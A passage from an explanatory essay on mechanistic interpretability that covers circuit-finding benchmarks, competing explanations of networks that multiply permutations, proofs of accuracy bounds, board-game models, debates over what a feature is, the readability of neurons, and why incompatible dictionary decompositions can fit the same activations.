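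Gupta and colleagues scored circuit-finding methods by having each one rank a network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They compared five methods on 16 networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts it can remove. An earlier comparison of the two, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, was inconclusive. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a version of Edge Attribution Patching, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes). The plain version of Edge Attribution Patching did poorly.

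This ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in them, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every test, and small gradients put some of the methods at a disadvantage. This weakens their argument that methods which fail on the benchmark will also fail on large models, since a method could fail on the benchmark because of a quirk that large models lack.

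The networks resemble ordinarily trained ones more than Tracr's do. Their weights have a similar distribution, and removing the parts that ACDC rejects affects their accuracy in a more similar way. But ordinary training might still have arranged the computation differently from the program. Experimenters force a network to follow a program so that they know which one it follows, but the result may be unnatural. Each network also runs only one small algorithm, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them. Other researchers plant known behaviors in full-sized language models by fine-tuning.

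### Two explanations of the same network

Knowing a network's task does not show which algorithm it uses, because many algorithms can perform the same task. An exhaustive count found many incompatible explanations even for a tiny network that computes exclusive-or. The best-studied dispute of this kind concerns networks that multiply elements of a finite *group*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with any other, and every element has an inverse. The main example is the group of 120 *permutations*, or rearrangements, of five items, where multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other.

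There are only 14,400 pairs of permutations, so researchers can check a network's answer to every possible question. The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer. For inputs *a* and *b*, the score for each candidate answer *c* is

$$f(c \mid a,b) = w(c) + \sum_i u_i(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\,l_i(a) + r_i(b)\,]$$

Neuron *i* adds a number $l_i(a)$ for the left input to a number $r_i(b)$ for the right one, applies ReLU to the sum, and raises or lowers each candidate's score through $u_i(c)$. The first term, $w(c)$, is a fixed offset. These networks first memorize their training examples, and much later they suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly.

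Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(*a*) to each element so that multiplying matrices mirrors multiplying elements: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). On a clock face, for example, each hour can stand for a rotation by 30 degrees. To add 5 and 9, one rotates by 150 degrees and then by 270, which has the same effect as a rotation by 60, or 2 o'clock. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

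1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate *c*, undo *c* by multiplying by ρ(*c*⁻¹), and use the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries) as the score.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when *c* is the right answer. On the clock, the trace is 2 for the right hour and about 1.73 for the hours on either side.

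Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence from a network trained on permutations of five items. First, the traces from just two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores. These were the "sign", which is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4×4 matrices. Second, almost all the variance in the input weights lay in the subspaces of the same two representations. Third, they could recover the product matrices ρ(*ab*) almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Finally, removing the standard product matrix from the neurons' activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that the algorithm does not use left the loss unchanged.

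Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. Some subsets of a group are themselves groups, called subgroups, such as the 24 permutations that leave item 5 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a *coset*. For example, all permutations that move an item from place 1 to place 5 form a coset.

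A neuron can use cosets to rule out answers. For example, it can test whether the combined permutation moves an item from place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves the item from place 1 to an intermediate place, and the second moves an item from some intermediate place to place 5. The combined permutation moves the item from 1 to 5 exactly when these two intermediate places are the same. If the places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron can subtract the value of the first intermediate place from that of the second. When the places match, the difference is zero and so is the neuron's output. When the output is positive, the places don't match, and the output weights can lower the scores of all candidates that move an item from 1 to 5. ReLU also turns negative differences into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Together,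 the results for all 25 pairs of starting and final places identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. They compared how much each neuron's input values varied within the cosets of a subgroup and overall. For more than 99% of the neurons, the values varied less within the cosets of some subgroup, and usually they barely varied there at all. Removing the remaining neurons changed the accuracy of only two of the 128 networks, to 99% and 98%.

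They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets just as well. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one, so the trace for a candidate *c* depends only on how many items *c* sends to the same place as the right answer does. It is 4 for the right answer and 2 for a candidate that differs by one swap. A network that rules out candidates place by place will also tend to give higher scores to those that agree with the right answer in more places, without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of the lookup table or the matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where matrix multiplication is just multiplying two numbers.

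### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions on whole networks. They exchanged the left and right inputs' weights, reversed signs, and replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help because one neuron could then detect mismatches in both directions. Every result matched their prediction. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then ran the same interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset explanation cannot apply. The accuracies, averaged over 128 runs of each kind, were:

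| Change to the network | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign on the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign on both sides | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had thought that only cosets explained this strange property, but Wu and colleagues found a more general reason. ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and in these networks the contributions from *x* cancel out. Using |*x*| instead therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that is already nearly always right. Stander and colleagues had urged researchers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until they were thoroughly tested. Their own interventions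 could have refuted the coset account, but the results were only weak evidence for it.

The control may be imperfect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) explains modular addition through *approximate cosets*, which generalize exact ones, and connects them to the coset circuits in permutation networks. If that is right, the two kinds of network share part of a mechanism, which could be one reason they respond alike. The exact coset account still cannot be true of addition modulo 53.

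Wu and colleagues looked more closely at the weights and found that both sides had described real properties. In the standard representation, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions stand for the five items, and each permutation's matrix shuffles them. Most neurons belong to a pair of these vectors, *p* and *q*, and a fixed vector *v* that they all share. Adding up a complete set of such neurons gives, up to scale,

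$$f(c \mid a,b) = -\sum_{p,q} p^\top \rho(a^{-1} c\, b^{-1})\, q \;\, \mathrm{ReLU}[\,v \cdot (p-q)\,]$$

If *c* is the right answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity, and each term depends on the dot product of *p* and *q*. When *p* and *q* are the same vector, the dot product is 1, but the ReLU factor is zero. For any other pair, the dot product is −1/4, so every active term adds to the score. If *c* is wrong, the matrix shuffles the vectors, and some active terms have a dot product of 1 and lower the score. The weights come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. But the network does not need to multiply ρ(*a*) by ρ(*b*) as a separate step.

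The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit therefore takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

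To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy, following a method from Jason Gross and others. They wrote a program, called a *verifier*, that receives a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is false. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
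2. Calculate the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit. On those inputs, the real network must be right.

Running the network on all 14,400 inputs gives its exact accuracy without requiring an explanation of how it works. A good explanation should give a bound close to that accuracy with less computation. In the new explanation, the idealized network's scores depend only on the combination *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹, so finding the margin for one input gives the margin for every input.

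Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The verifier based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The verifier based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed accuracy close to 100% for roughly half the networks, but 0% for most of the rest. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause, such as a vector *v* that varied between neurons or missing pairs of *p* and *q*. For the 55 networks without these defects, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%. Wu and colleagues also could not get a useful bound from the account by Chughtai and colleagues, which had left open how ReLU carries out the multiplication.

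The guarantees and the closer reading of the weights supported the new account, but only for about half the networks. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation because it covers every input and limits how much the network can differ from the description. A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation because, as Wu and colleagues point out, turning an informal explanation into a verifier takes judgment, and their verifier may have been needlessly pessimistic about cosets. The method also requires a defined right answer for every input, which exists for multiplying permutations but not for continuing ordinary text.

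### Known boards, unknown computation

Models trained on board games are closer to language models, because they learn to predict the next token in a long sequence. The best known is OthelloGPT, which Kenneth Li and others trained on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. It receives only a list of moves and predicts a legal next move. A similar model trained on 16 million human chess games predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The moves and the rules determine what is on every square, so researchers can calculate the exact values of many properties that the model might represent.

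*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used that record to score sparse autoencoders. It listed 768 properties for chess, one for each combination of a square and a type of piece, and 128 for Othello. The first measure, *coverage*, takes the highest F1 score any latent achieves in detecting each property and averages those scores over all the properties. The second, *board reconstruction*, selects latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a property. It then predicts that a property is present in a new game whenever one of that property's latents fires, and calculates the F1 score of those predictions for the whole board.

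They also scored autoencoders trained on a copy of each model with random weights, and supervised *linear probes* trained on labeled boards. The best results were:

| Measure | Autoencoder, random weights | Autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
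| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores with random weights show that the autoencoders' success depends on something the models learned. The probes show that nearly the whole board is readable from the activations, so the autoencoders miss some of this information or divide it up differently. For example, a latent might fire only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4. If that happens in 30% of the positions with a knight on f3, the latent has perfect precision for the knight but a recall of 0.3, which gives an F1 of 0.46. Several such latents together could still reconstruct the board well.

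Coverage counts a latent of this kind as a poor match, but that is a mistake only if the model uses a variable for the knight alone. The record of the board can't show whether it does, because it lists only properties that are true of a position, and the researchers chose which ones to list. Even the obvious choice can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually depend on whose turn it is, and indicate "my king" rather than "the white king". To avoid the problem, they used only the activations just before white's moves.

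The measures are still useful for comparing autoencoders. Doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 did not change the usual scores for reconstruction error and sparsity, but it improved the match with the board. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may omit important concepts, and that a comparable list for natural language is hard to make.

Reading a property from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained probes on OthelloGPT that distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move breaks. They did not test whether pushing the activations toward an illegal move would change what the model does, leaving that to future work.

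There is better evidence that the model uses the board itself. Cao and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers edited the model's internal record of the board and its predicted moves changed accordingly. They also describe work by Jennifer Lin and others, who found a neuron that fires after a capturing move and updates the record by flipping the opponent's discs. These results concern particular edits and parts of the network, so they don't rule out other ways the model could get from past moves to a prediction.

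According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and others found that a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games could treat a move as legal after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the board can be read almost perfectly from its activations, even though the model is probably relying on memorized patterns in move sequences.

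## Why the true features of a production language model are unknown

Researchers could use the rules of Othello to list properties to look for inside OthelloGPT, although the list could not show what the model computes. No such list exists for general text. The developers of a production model know how they trained it and can read every number inside it, but they don't know what the numbers represent.

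### What training leaves open

Developers choose the training text, the network's architecture and the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The loss depends only on the model's predictions, so two networks that store information differently but make the same predictions have the same loss.

Suppose that later layers need two quantities, *s* and *t*. One network stores them directly. Another stores *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*, and its next layer recovers *s* as half the sum of the stored numbers and *t* as half their difference. If *s* is 3 and *t* is 1, the first network holds (3, 1) and the second holds (4, 2), yet their outputs agree on every text. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings. If *h* is an embedding and *W* the weights that read it, one can multiply *h*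 by any invertible matrix *M* and compensate in the weights:

$$(W M^{-1})(M h) = W h$$

The model behaves exactly as before, but each number in the embedding now has a different meaning.

In a network compiled by Tracr, the variable `is_x` was named before it was assigned a dimension. Researchers studying a production model start with the numbers and have to work out what they represent. Those who work for the company that holds the weights, at least, have the access they need. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that, unlike neuroscientists, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. If a neuron has the value 0.37, they can list every multiplication and addition that produced it and every later number that depends on it, but this arithmetic doesn't show which numbers correspond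 to concepts such as code errors or bridges.

### Three definitions of a feature

To draw up such a correspondence, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions.

The loosest definition of a feature is any function of the input. "The text is in Arabic" qualifies, and so does the number of commas divided by the number of verbs. There are infinitely many such functions, and every latent in every dictionary is one, so under this definition no method could return a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues thought this definition fit poorly because the properties they had observed seemed special and recurred across separately trained networks.

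A stricter definition limits features to properties humans understand. This would exclude some of the most interesting cases. If AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had described, the structure would not count as a feature until somebody understood it. The network's set of features would then change with human knowledge even if the network stayed the same. People also understand countless properties that a given network does not represent, so they would still need another way to decide which of them are features of that network.

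Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with the third definition in mind, in which a feature is *a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron*. This definition excludes arbitrary mixtures and allows for properties that nobody understands yet. But to apply it, a researcher would have to train a larger network, find the neuron and recognize what it stands for, which is the original problem in a bigger network. Even if the search succeeds, the smaller network may not represent the property, and if it fails, an even larger network might still have the neuron.

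A model's features can also change with its size. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an image classifier, across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had a single neuron for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for specific cars in larger versions. Whether "car" is a feature by the third definition may therefore depend on how large a model one considers.

More recent definitions are easier to test but don't produce a list of a model's features either. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Researchers can test a candidate against this definition, but Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that changes how often a model refuses requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*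 (2026) lists uses of "feature" for single neurons, directions and nodes in a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature" itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for a part of the model and for the thing that part represents. Philosophers call the part the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. For example, a direction in the residual stream can be a vehicle whose content is the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the two leaves the harder problem of what gives a vehicle one content rather than another. It might be the inputs that activate the vehicle, or the vehicle's effects on the output.

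The code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet might mean "this code contains a bug", since it fired on faulty code, or "an error message comes next", since amplifying it produced an error message. Bugs and error messages occur together so often that researchers can't use most ordinary text to tell which label is true. Even if they found a case that separated the two, they would need a theory of content to decide.

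### The strong feature hypothesis

Most methods for finding features assume that features are directions. In 2024 Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that much of the field was relying on a stronger assumption without defending it. This assumption, the *strong feature hypothesis*, is that everything the model represents is a direction (the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis) and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both parts were true, a large enough catalog of labeled directions would describe the model completely. Smith considers the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis well supported and doubts the rest.

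One of Smith's reasons is that simple concepts are hard to identify. "Dog" may be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and a bigger dictionary can always divide concepts further. Smith imagines a model that represents colored shapes using three directions for color and three for shape. A large autoencoder might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The usual training loss would favor this. If the color and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a red circle uses two latents with a total penalty of 2λ in the six-latent dictionary, but one latent with a penalty of about 1.41λ in the nine-latent dictionary. The nine latents would reconstruct the activations perfectly without showing that the model represents color and shape separately.

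A variable may also have no meaning outside the computation. For example, many computer programs contain a counter that records how many times a loop has run. The counter has a precise function, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a person who looked only at inputs that made it large would struggle to work out what it records. Smith sees no reason why a language model could not have such variables. The role of a direction may also vary between texts. In small language models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural within a particular circuit, but many of them seemed to have a more specific role on the texts that activated them most strongly.

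The most radical objection is that a model's behavior can reflect knowledge that no variable inside it encodes. Smith takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, like a cell in a spreadsheet, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system is disposed to act. When the chess program AlphaZero ranks one move above another after a long search through possible continuations, nothing inside it may record why the move is better, because the ranking results from the whole search. On this view, circuits may be more fundamental than features, and features may be by-products of some circuits.

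AlphaZero is a convenient example because it runs an explicit search, but Smith would be surprised to find a literal search inside a language model. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not that language models have much of it. OthelloGPT may be a closer comparison, since it predicts legal moves almost perfectly but probably relies on memorized patterns rather than the rules.

There are also reasons to expect features to be directions. Elhage and colleagues note that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and suspect that other kinds of representation would usually be inefficient. Simple classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a single direction can change what a model does. These results show that many directions are meaningful, which Smith accepts, but they can't rule out other kinds of features, because the methods used test only for directions.

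### Features that need more than one direction

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported concepts that a single direction cannot represent. The paper used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in two open language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and another open model, Llama 3 8B, used these circles to answer questions such as "What day is four days after Friday?"

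Placing the days of the week on a circle takes two dimensions. If Monday is at 0 degrees and the seven days are evenly spaced, moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51.4 degrees. Friday is at 205.7 degrees, and four more steps lead past Monday to Tuesday, at 51.4 degrees. The horizontal coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because it is 0.62 for both. The vertical coordinate is different for all seven days, but it doesn't keep them in order. It rises by 0.78 from Monday to Tuesday and falls by 0.54 from Wednesday to Thursday, so moving forward one day doesn't change it by a fixed amount. With both coordinates, every move to the next day is the same rotation.

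An autoencoder with one latent for each day of the week can reconstruct all seven points, and each latent can have an accurate label. But the labels would leave out the arrangement of the points, which makes the addition possible.

Even this standard example is now in dispute. The 2024 paper found that the circles respect a continuous notion of time, which suggests that a position between two days could have its own meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested whether ordinary text ever produces activations in those positions. It took 16-token excerpts, each ending in a weekday, from a large collection of web text and located the final token's activation in the plane that shows the circle best. The points were scattered. The preceding words might sometimes move "Monday" part of the way toward "Tuesday", or they might shift all seven days together without changing their arrangement. To distinguish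 these possibilities, the paper replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes any shared shift. Most of the effect of context was a shared shift, and activations from natural text did not systematically fall between days.

The two results are compatible. A model might be able to use positions between days when an experimenter sets its activations to them, even if ordinary text almost never produces them. One researcher can then describe a ring and another can describe seven separate directions that happen to lie in a plane. They disagree about whether the positions between days belong to the feature.

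An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, argues that features with several dimensions would require little change to most current work, provided that representations still combine by addition and scaling. If they don't, the article concludes, researchers would have to start over. Barez and colleagues cite several possible exceptions that are more serious than multidimensional features, including features that interact nonlinearly, and treat the linear hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

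### The return to neurons

Neurons seem to avoid the problem of choosing directions. Storing *s* + *t* and *s* − *t* instead of *s* and *t* fails inside an MLP, because an activation function such as ReLU acts on each number separately. If *s* is 1 and *t* is 3, the stored numbers are 4 and −2, and ReLU turns them into 4 and 0. If *s* is 0 and *t* is 4, the result is also 4 and 0, so the next layer can't recover the original pair. The architecture therefore makes the neurons' axes special. Researchers call these axes a *privileged basis*, which the residual stream lacks.

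Researchers mostly gave up on neurons because they couldn't make sense of them. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3-32B, a 2025 open model, and estimated that 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

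The first part of Cammarata's argument concerns the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. When Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019, they thought the network was storing the car feature across those neurons for later neurons to recover. According to Cammarata, nothing reads that combination of neurons. The second part is that architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

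Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably report two unrelated functions, while someone who had followed its training could report one. Cammarata says that the 90% estimate depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as "one thing". The estimate is therefore a judgment about how to describe neurons, and there is no independent list of their functions to check it against.

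Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tried to make the case more measurable by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and found that most neurons have a single function or one that clearly dominates. A language model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

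The detection result is less impressive because random text is an easy comparison. A judge who knows only that a neuron is related to Colorado can reject a random passage about cooking. Distinguishing Colorado from Utah would be a much harder test of the description. The analysis also includes random-direction baselines, which are important because arbitrary directions can have plausible descriptions too. If neurons are special units, they should score higher than random directions on the same tests, and the size of that gap matters more than the neurons' own score.

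The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also grew with size in the other three families of dense models. Tigges and colleagues had left an always-active expert in their model untouched, and including it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. A circuit for a single behavior can be much smaller, but a complete account of how a large model processes one token would still involve many neurons, even if every one had a clear label.

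The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire drew its conclusions from, and would like to see tests on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary documents might fail on the inputs people most want explained. Results for other networks also conflict with Goodfire's conclusions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is old, so this is weak evidence about current language models.

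Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also uses this property to audit models. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have nothing in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases (the program is John the Ripper). An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

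Using this view of neurons, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. These results weaken the old reasons for avoiding neurons. They don't give each neuron a single correct label, because "John" describes the neuron's output and gives little information about when it fires. The 1% figure also covers only concepts contributed at the same moment, so a neuron could still serve different functions in different texts, since its activation can be positive or negative and later layers may respond to different parts of its vector.

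If further tests confirm these results, it would be harder to justify training a second network just to make MLP layers readable. Neurons also have a practical advantage, because two researchers who study the same neuron are studying the same object, which isn't true of latents from two different dictionaries. But the results could not show that neurons are always the right size of unit, because a computation might depend on a group of neurons that can only be understood together.

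Knowing what each neuron responds to would not settle the argument over superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things from one explanation for it, that features outnumber dimensions. Two features can lie along perpendicular directions halfway between the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream when no neuron is polysemantic. A large model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so even if every neuron had exactly one function, their output vectors would have to overlap there.

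### Unknown, or not there to be known

Saying that a production model has no ground truth can mean either that a single correct decomposition exists but nobody knows it, or that no single correct decomposition exists. Williams and colleagues argue that the field often assumes the first, as when researchers speak of carving networks at their joints, and that it should take the second more seriously.

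Williams and colleagues give the example of *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides one latent into several more specific ones. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for code errors and another has twenty, each for a different kind of error. If there is one true decomposition, at most one of the dictionaries is right, and researchers need a way to find out which. Otherwise, both can be right, just as a biologist can study an organism, its organs or its cells without any of these being the real level. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to suit different purposes.

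The first reading is true by construction for synthetic data, because a program generated the activations from a list of features. People wrote a language model's training text without such a list. If separately trained models arrived at the same internal variables, that would support the first reading, because it would suggest that the task itself determines them. Barez and colleagues find reasonable evidence that similar algorithms and attention patterns recur across models. The evidence that the representations themselves converge is weaker and relies on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. Disagreement between dictionaries trained on the same model is also relevant.

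The dispute over networks that multiply permutations suggests that each reading is right about some claims. Both sides described real properties of the same weights, so the network could be described in terms of either representations or cosets. But whether it multiplied two matrices as a separate step was a question of fact, and a closer look at the weights showed that it did not need to. Similarly, there may be no single answer to how finely to divide "code error" in a language model, but there is a fact about whether a later layer responds to a particular direction.

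### The network as a complete record

One could argue that ground truth isn't missing, because every step of a network's computation can be inspected. If a researcher predicts that silencing a certain neuron will halve the probability of "John" after a given prompt, they can check this exactly by running the network with that neuron silenced, without any agreement on what a feature is.

In their most demanding test, Tigges and colleagues silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. A judge model then used only a written description of the neuron to estimate how strongly it should have fired on each token. When the neuron was strongly active, replacing its activations with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage. A vague or mistaken description would have produced bad estimates, so the test can provide evidence against a description even when no one knows the correct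 one.

The reply is right about predictions of this kind, but a prediction has to be about something the record contains. To test "This neuron fires on texts about dishonesty", somebody must first decide which texts are about dishonesty, and examining the network can't settle that. The record also covers only the inputs that someone runs. Researchers could check all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible texts of ten tokens.

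Exact prediction is not enough for an explanation, because a copy of the network would predict every activation exactly without explaining any of them. An interpretation is useful because it is much shorter than the network, so it has to leave things out. Researchers can leave out different things and still predict the same results on every input they have tried.

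## Why incompatible explanations can pass the same test

Two incompatible explanations of what a network computes can pass the same test. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for each of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, defining explanations as identifiable if only one explanation of a given behavior meets a fixed set of standards.

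Two dictionaries can differ without conflicting if they describe the same model at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behavior and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. More data of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because both fit that data.

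### Two dictionaries for three activations

Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Suppose a layer produces only the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all equally often. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B has these two and also (1, 1). Both rebuild every activation perfectly, but with different numbers of active latents:

| Activation | Active latents in A | Active latents in B |
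|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 |

B is sparser. The penalty in the usual training loss, which depends on length as well, is also lower for B, averaging 1.14λ compared with 1.33λ for A.

If the model has two variables, one for French text and one for legal text, then A is right. B is wrong because its latent for French legal text matches no variable, and its latent for French fires on only half of the French texts. An autoencoder with three latents would still tend to learn B. In another model, B might be right because a later layer treats French legal text as a separate category. The activations could be identical in both models, so neither reconstruction nor sparsity can show which dictionary is correct. An autoencoder with only two latents would learn A in both cases, although A is right for only one of the models.

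### Feature absorption

The same thing happens when one feature is a special case of another. A dictionary needs two active latents to represent the word "short" and the fact that it starts with S, unless the latent for "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S". The latent for "starts with S" can then stay off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that it lowers the loss when features form a hierarchy.

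Researchers tested an autoencoder with four latents on four planted features, at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made one change, adding a hierarchy in which feature 1 could occur only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but stayed off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. The other two latents remained correct. The autoencoder had the right number of latents, every feature was a direction, and there was no superposition, so the hierarchy alone caused the failure.

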